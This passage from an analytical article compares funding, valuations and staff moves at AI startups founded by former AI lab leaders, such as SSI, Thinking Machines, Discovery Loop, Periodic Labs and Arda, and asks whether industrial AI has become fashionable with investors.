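Most investors in SSI have had little except Sutskever's record to judge it by. Nvidia had more, because SSI gave Nvidia rare access to its secret research before the deal. But Nvidia also makes the computers that SSI plans to use. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI expects its computing power to grow tenfold within 12 months. Some of Nvidia's investment will presumably return to it as sales.

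Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker that lets customers adapt models to their own data. It released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026. It released a second-generation model in November, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The company's revenue is above $100 million a year, according to Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones*.

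Thinking Machines Lab's next valuation is still uncertain. In late 2025 it was discussing a valuation of $50 billion. According to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, by September 2026 it was in talks at $40 billion or more, which would be up to 400 times its yearly revenue. The raise under discussion then grew to $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). In November The Tribune still listed the $2 billion round of July 2025 as the company's funding.

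### AI for science

Dean left Google in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop with Vinyals and two other long-time colleagues. The company wants to automate the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment, judging the result and learning from it. It is starting with machine learning, where it can run experiments on its own computers. It is also its own first customer. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reports that the company has 43 staff and has run more than 5,000 automated improvement cycles. Dean says each employee is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but he gave no data.

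Mirendil has a similar aim for fields such as biology and materials science. Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025 to start it, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*.

Periodic Labs is the most similar of the three to Arda because its experiments happen in the physical world. Its AI reads the scientific literature, proposes a material and directs a robotic laboratory that mixes powders to make the material and then tests it. The test result serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, as Financial Express explains in *IITian rejects Meta’s million-dollar job offer to launch an Nvidia-backed startup*.

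Lab experiments are slower than checking a sum, for the same reason that testing assembly plans on a workbench is slow. The advantage is that a competitor can't get the results just by running more computers, and the same is true of a factory's own records. Scientists rarely publish failed experiments, so Periodic's records of its failures could be especially hard to copy.

A materials lab can also tolerate failures that a factory can't. If nine out of ten powders turn out useless, the tenth may still be a better magnet, but customers wouldn't buy drones from a production line that failed as often.

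### Rival labs and returns

Schulman and Leike both went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Leike had complained about safety at OpenAI, so his move was a choice between employers and is very little evidence of which markets he thought promising. Schulman stayed at Anthropic for less than a year before joining Murati.

Zoph left OpenAI on the same day as McGrew and became chief technology officer of Thinking Machines. He returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with Luke Metz, another Thinking Machines co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of its founding team. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that at least two more researchers were leaving the same week. Weng later returned to OpenAI too. Meta had already hired one co-founder of Thinking Machines and one of SSI.

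Kahn and Goldman suggest several reasons why new labs struggle to keep people. The established companies can pay more in cash, and their shares are easier to sell or closer to a stock-market listing. They also get priority when buying AI chips. A former OpenAI researcher told them the departures were mostly about money, though unclear product plans had also frustrated some staff. At OpenAI, Zoph was to report to the head of applications instead of the head of research, which may mean he wanted to work on products.

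His return counts against the idea that leaders are simply abandoning the big labs. It doesn't prove that start-ups are a poor opportunity, since OpenAI could afford to outbid his own company for him. Big labs may also outbid Arda for its AI researchers, although Arda needs fewer chips and can offer them work on a product that a customer already uses.

Companies sometimes keep a financial stake in the work of leaders who leave and don't return. Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in Discovery Loop as Dean was leaving, and it is also an investor in SSI, so it will share in the gains if either start-up succeeds.

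### Prometheus

Much more money has gone into industrial AI than the table suggests, because the table leaves out Prometheus, the biggest company in the field. Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj, who run Prometheus together, didn't lead research at any of the five labs. Bezos founded Amazon, and Bajaj co-founded Verily, Alphabet's life-sciences company.

Prometheus launched in November 2025 with $6.2 billion. In June 2026 it raised another $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion, from Jeff Bezos and investors including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock. It has about 150 staff. Verdict's *Jeff Bezos’s Prometheus secures $12bn funding at $41bn valuation* reports that the company has hired people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, but doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether any of them had led a team.

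Prometheus calls its goal an "artificial general engineer". It wants to help engineers design, simulate and prototype products as complicated as jet engines before production starts. According to The Indian Express' *Jeff Bezos’s Prometheus raises $12bn to build AI ‘engineer’*, Bezos says that improving an existing engine by 10% can take a decade, and Prometheus claims it could make the cycle from idea to finished product ten times faster.

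That would create work for Arda. A drone maker that now revises its design every four months would revise it every 12 days. Even a robot line that could be reprogrammed in five days would be out of date about 40% of the time. Faster design isn't very useful if the factory can't keep up, which is a good argument for Arda's product and also a reason for Prometheus to build a similar one.

Prometheus has shown no products yet. Its executives admit that engineering has no equivalent of the internet's supply of text. The same shortage of data led OpenAI to close its robotics team. Bezos says the company will generate much of the data by computer, which is expensive, as The Decoder reported in *Jeff Bezos' AI startup Prometheus closes $12 billion round*. If that means simulation, Prometheus will have to handle details that simulations leave out, as McGrew's team did when a screw hole kept catching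 the edge of a block.

### Other industrial founders

Several founders who haven't led an AI lab are also working on factories. Chris Power's Hadrian, which makes precision parts in automated factories, raised $1.37 billion at a valuation of $7.87 billion, according to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #205*, whose author has invested in Hadrian. The round is about six times Arda's total funding.

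Jonathan Winer's Foundational Industries is much smaller than Arda but makes almost the same promise. Winer, who previously invested in infrastructure at an Alphabet company, says his system can turn a description of a product into a parts list and a manufacturing process almost instantly. Foundational plans to make the products itself, starting with metal enclosures for data-centre equipment. It has raised $25 million and has so far built its factory only in software, as Lazarus reported in *Forget robots on assembly lines* (2026).

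Because Foundational owns the factory, it pays for the scrap if a plan doesn't account for a cable that won't bend. But it doesn't have to persuade another company's engineers to use its software, or wait for them to say what went wrong.

Winer and McGrew give similar reasons for building in the United States, but Winer is more worried about China's factories, which he says are already among the most automated in the world. He thinks they need to run constantly to justify their state subsidies, so an American factory could win customers who want small or unusual orders. This argument applies better to custom enclosures than to mass-produced goods like smartphones.

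### What a founder's choice can show

McGrew could have joined another lab, started one or kept advising Murati's, but he chose to work on factories. He is probably as well placed as anyone to judge what AI models will soon be able to do, and his choice deserves more weight than a forecast because he put his own time into it.

He also knew a lot about what the labs intended to build, and he thought their robotics plans were some way off. A founder who believed this might choose robotics to have a few years without competition from the labs, even if he thought coding would make more money. So his choice is better evidence about which markets the labs weren't about to enter than about which industry will gain most from AI. That evidence is also getting old, since he left OpenAI two years ago and labs change their plans.

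The main difficulty is that McGrew has wanted a robotics company since 2016. Suppose the chance that industry is the best opportunity for a founder like him starts at 50%. A founder with no particular interest in factories might start an industrial company 40% of the time if it is the best opportunity, and 10% of the time if it isn't. Seeing that founder do it should raise the chance to 80%. For McGrew the figures might be 80% and 60%, because he would be tempted either way, and then his choice raises the chance only to 57%. (All these percentages are invented.)

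McGrew's timing may be more informative than his choice of field. He waited nine years to start the company he wanted, so something had presumably changed by 2025. But he had also left OpenAI by then, so he was free to start a company whether or not factories were ready. Arda began with software for people to use, so its timing is better evidence that AI can read engineering files than that robots can assemble things.

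Alphabet reorganised its AI division on the day that Dean announced Discovery Loop, and several leaders of Gemini, its main AI model, left. The newest version of Gemini was late. Dean may have left because he liked his new idea, because he disliked the reorganisation, or both.

Rishabh Agarwal's move to Periodic Labs seems more clearly motivated by belief in the field, though it could also have been a sensible financial bet. Agarwal, who wasn't a lab leader, gave up a pay package at Meta that he said was worth about ten times more than the reported $1 million. But founding staff usually get shares, and if he owned 1% of a company worth $7.5 billion, his stake would be worth $75 million on paper.

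### Who gets funded

A table like this one includes only founders who got funding. If ten former leaders wanted to build robots and ten wanted to build general AI, and investors backed two of the first group and eight of the second, the table would make it look as if almost none of them wanted to build robots. It also omits companies working in secret, as Arda did for its first year, and leaders who considered their options outside but kept their jobs.

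Investors are also paying partly for reputations. Observer's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation* (2025) described Murati's star power as a key reason investors had confidence in her company when it had no product. A lab background can be enough to attract investors, even without a leadership job. Humans&, whose chief executive had been a researcher at xAI, raised $480 million in its first round at a valuation of $4.48 billion, CNA reported in *AI startup Humans& raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation*.

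Arda's first round was $72 million, almost three times Foundational's, though the two companies make similar promises about factory planning. McGrew's reputation probably explains part of that gap, and Anduril's involvement and the co-founders' experience should explain another part.

Several of these companies share investors, so ten large rounds are much weaker evidence than ten independent decisions would be. Accel has backed Arda, Thinking Machines and Periodic Labs. Khosla Ventures helped to lead rounds for Arda and Discovery Loop, and Felicis invested in Arda and Periodic. Bezos put money into Periodic and Humans&. Dean himself invested in Periodic, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised the company.

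### Comparing the money

The companies that the twelve leaders founded or joined, leaving out the established labs, have raised about $12 billion in completed rounds.

| Field | Companies | Total raised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | SSI, Thinking Machines | $9.0 billion | 75% |
| Science and research | Discovery Loop, Mirendil, Periodic | $2.7 billion | 23% |
| Robots and industry | Arda | $0.2 billion | 2% |

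Discovery Loop could arguably count as a general lab, but reclassifying it wouldn't change Arda's share. The funding talks under way would shrink that share further if they succeed. Besides the Thinking Machines deal, Periodic was discussing raising at least $500 million at a $7.5 billion valuation in May 2026, according to gentic.news's summary of a Forbes report.

Adding Prometheus would turn industry's share into a majority, at about $18.4 billion of $30 billion, or 61%. Investors evidently see factories and engineering as more than a side issue, but they have given most of that money to people who never ran an AI lab.

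These totals also reflect how much each kind of work costs. Suppose investors expect two companies to each be worth $10 billion one day. One needs $5 billion of computers to train its models, and the other needs $200 million for engineers who apply existing models. The first must raise 25 times as much, although both are equally promising. McGrew had advised founders to use other companies' models where they could, so a founder who took his advice would look small in this comparison.

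Valuations are a slightly better guide to what investors expect. Arda's $1.5 billion valuation is slightly higher than Periodic's reported valuation in its first round, and Periodic's founders had comparable jobs. Hadrian is valued at five times as much as Arda, but it has to pay for factories and already has parts to sell.

### Has industry become the fashion?

There is a reasonable case that value is moving towards physical industry. If anyone can rent a good AI model, profits should go to whoever owns things that are harder to get, such as a working factory or years of test results. The Indian Express suggests that investors in Prometheus are betting on this kind of protection from competitors. McGrew made a similar argument about businesses that a start-up has to understand deeply.

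If the shift is real, manufacturers should be paying for what these companies make. Hadrian sells parts, so it is better evidence than Prometheus, which hasn't shown a product. Arda is in between, because Anduril uses its software daily but Arda hasn't disclosed what anyone pays for it. The former lab leaders' choices give less support, since only one of the twelve went into manufacturing, while five went into automated research and science.

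The valuations are the first reason to think fashion plays a part. SSI reached $32 billion without a product. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, describes another lab with nothing to sell that investors valued at $6 billion. Some of these bets may turn out well, but investors could not have based these valuations on sales. Industrial start-ups can benefit from the same enthusiasm when they describe themselves as AI companies.

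A fall in the market should help separate the two explanations. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, dropped 5.5% on 5 November 2026, leaving it about 12% below its October record. Chip shares fell much further. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether politics would slow data-centre construction.

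Investors are still funding well-known AI researchers. The day after the drop, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a deal nearly as large as the total raised by the twelve leaders' start-ups. Two weeks later, Mirendil announced its $1 billion round, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026). Discovery Loop followed on 2 December with a round that Dean called oversubscribed and that more than 200 individuals joined, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*.

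Private deals take months, though, so these investors may have decided to invest before shares fell. In September, Mirendil was already in talks to raise $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. It raised the money but, like Discovery Loop, didn't announce its valuation. That could mean investors had become more cautious, or only that the founders preferred privacy.

Wider funding figures don't settle the question, because one or two giant deals can change a week's total sharply. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) listed 27 American rounds worth $4 billion in the week to 14 November, down from 39 rounds worth $10.2 billion in the week to 12 September but up from 28 rounds worth $2.2 billion in the week to 1 August.

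Industrial companies may not be safer if spending on AI falls. Foundational's first customers are data-centre developers and chipmakers, and Arda is also looking for customers among data-centre suppliers. A slowdown in data-centre construction would hurt both companies. Arda's work for Anduril depends more on defence budgets, which gives Arda some protection.

Arda announced its latest round 16 days before the sell-off, and it hasn't yet had to ask investors what they would pay now.
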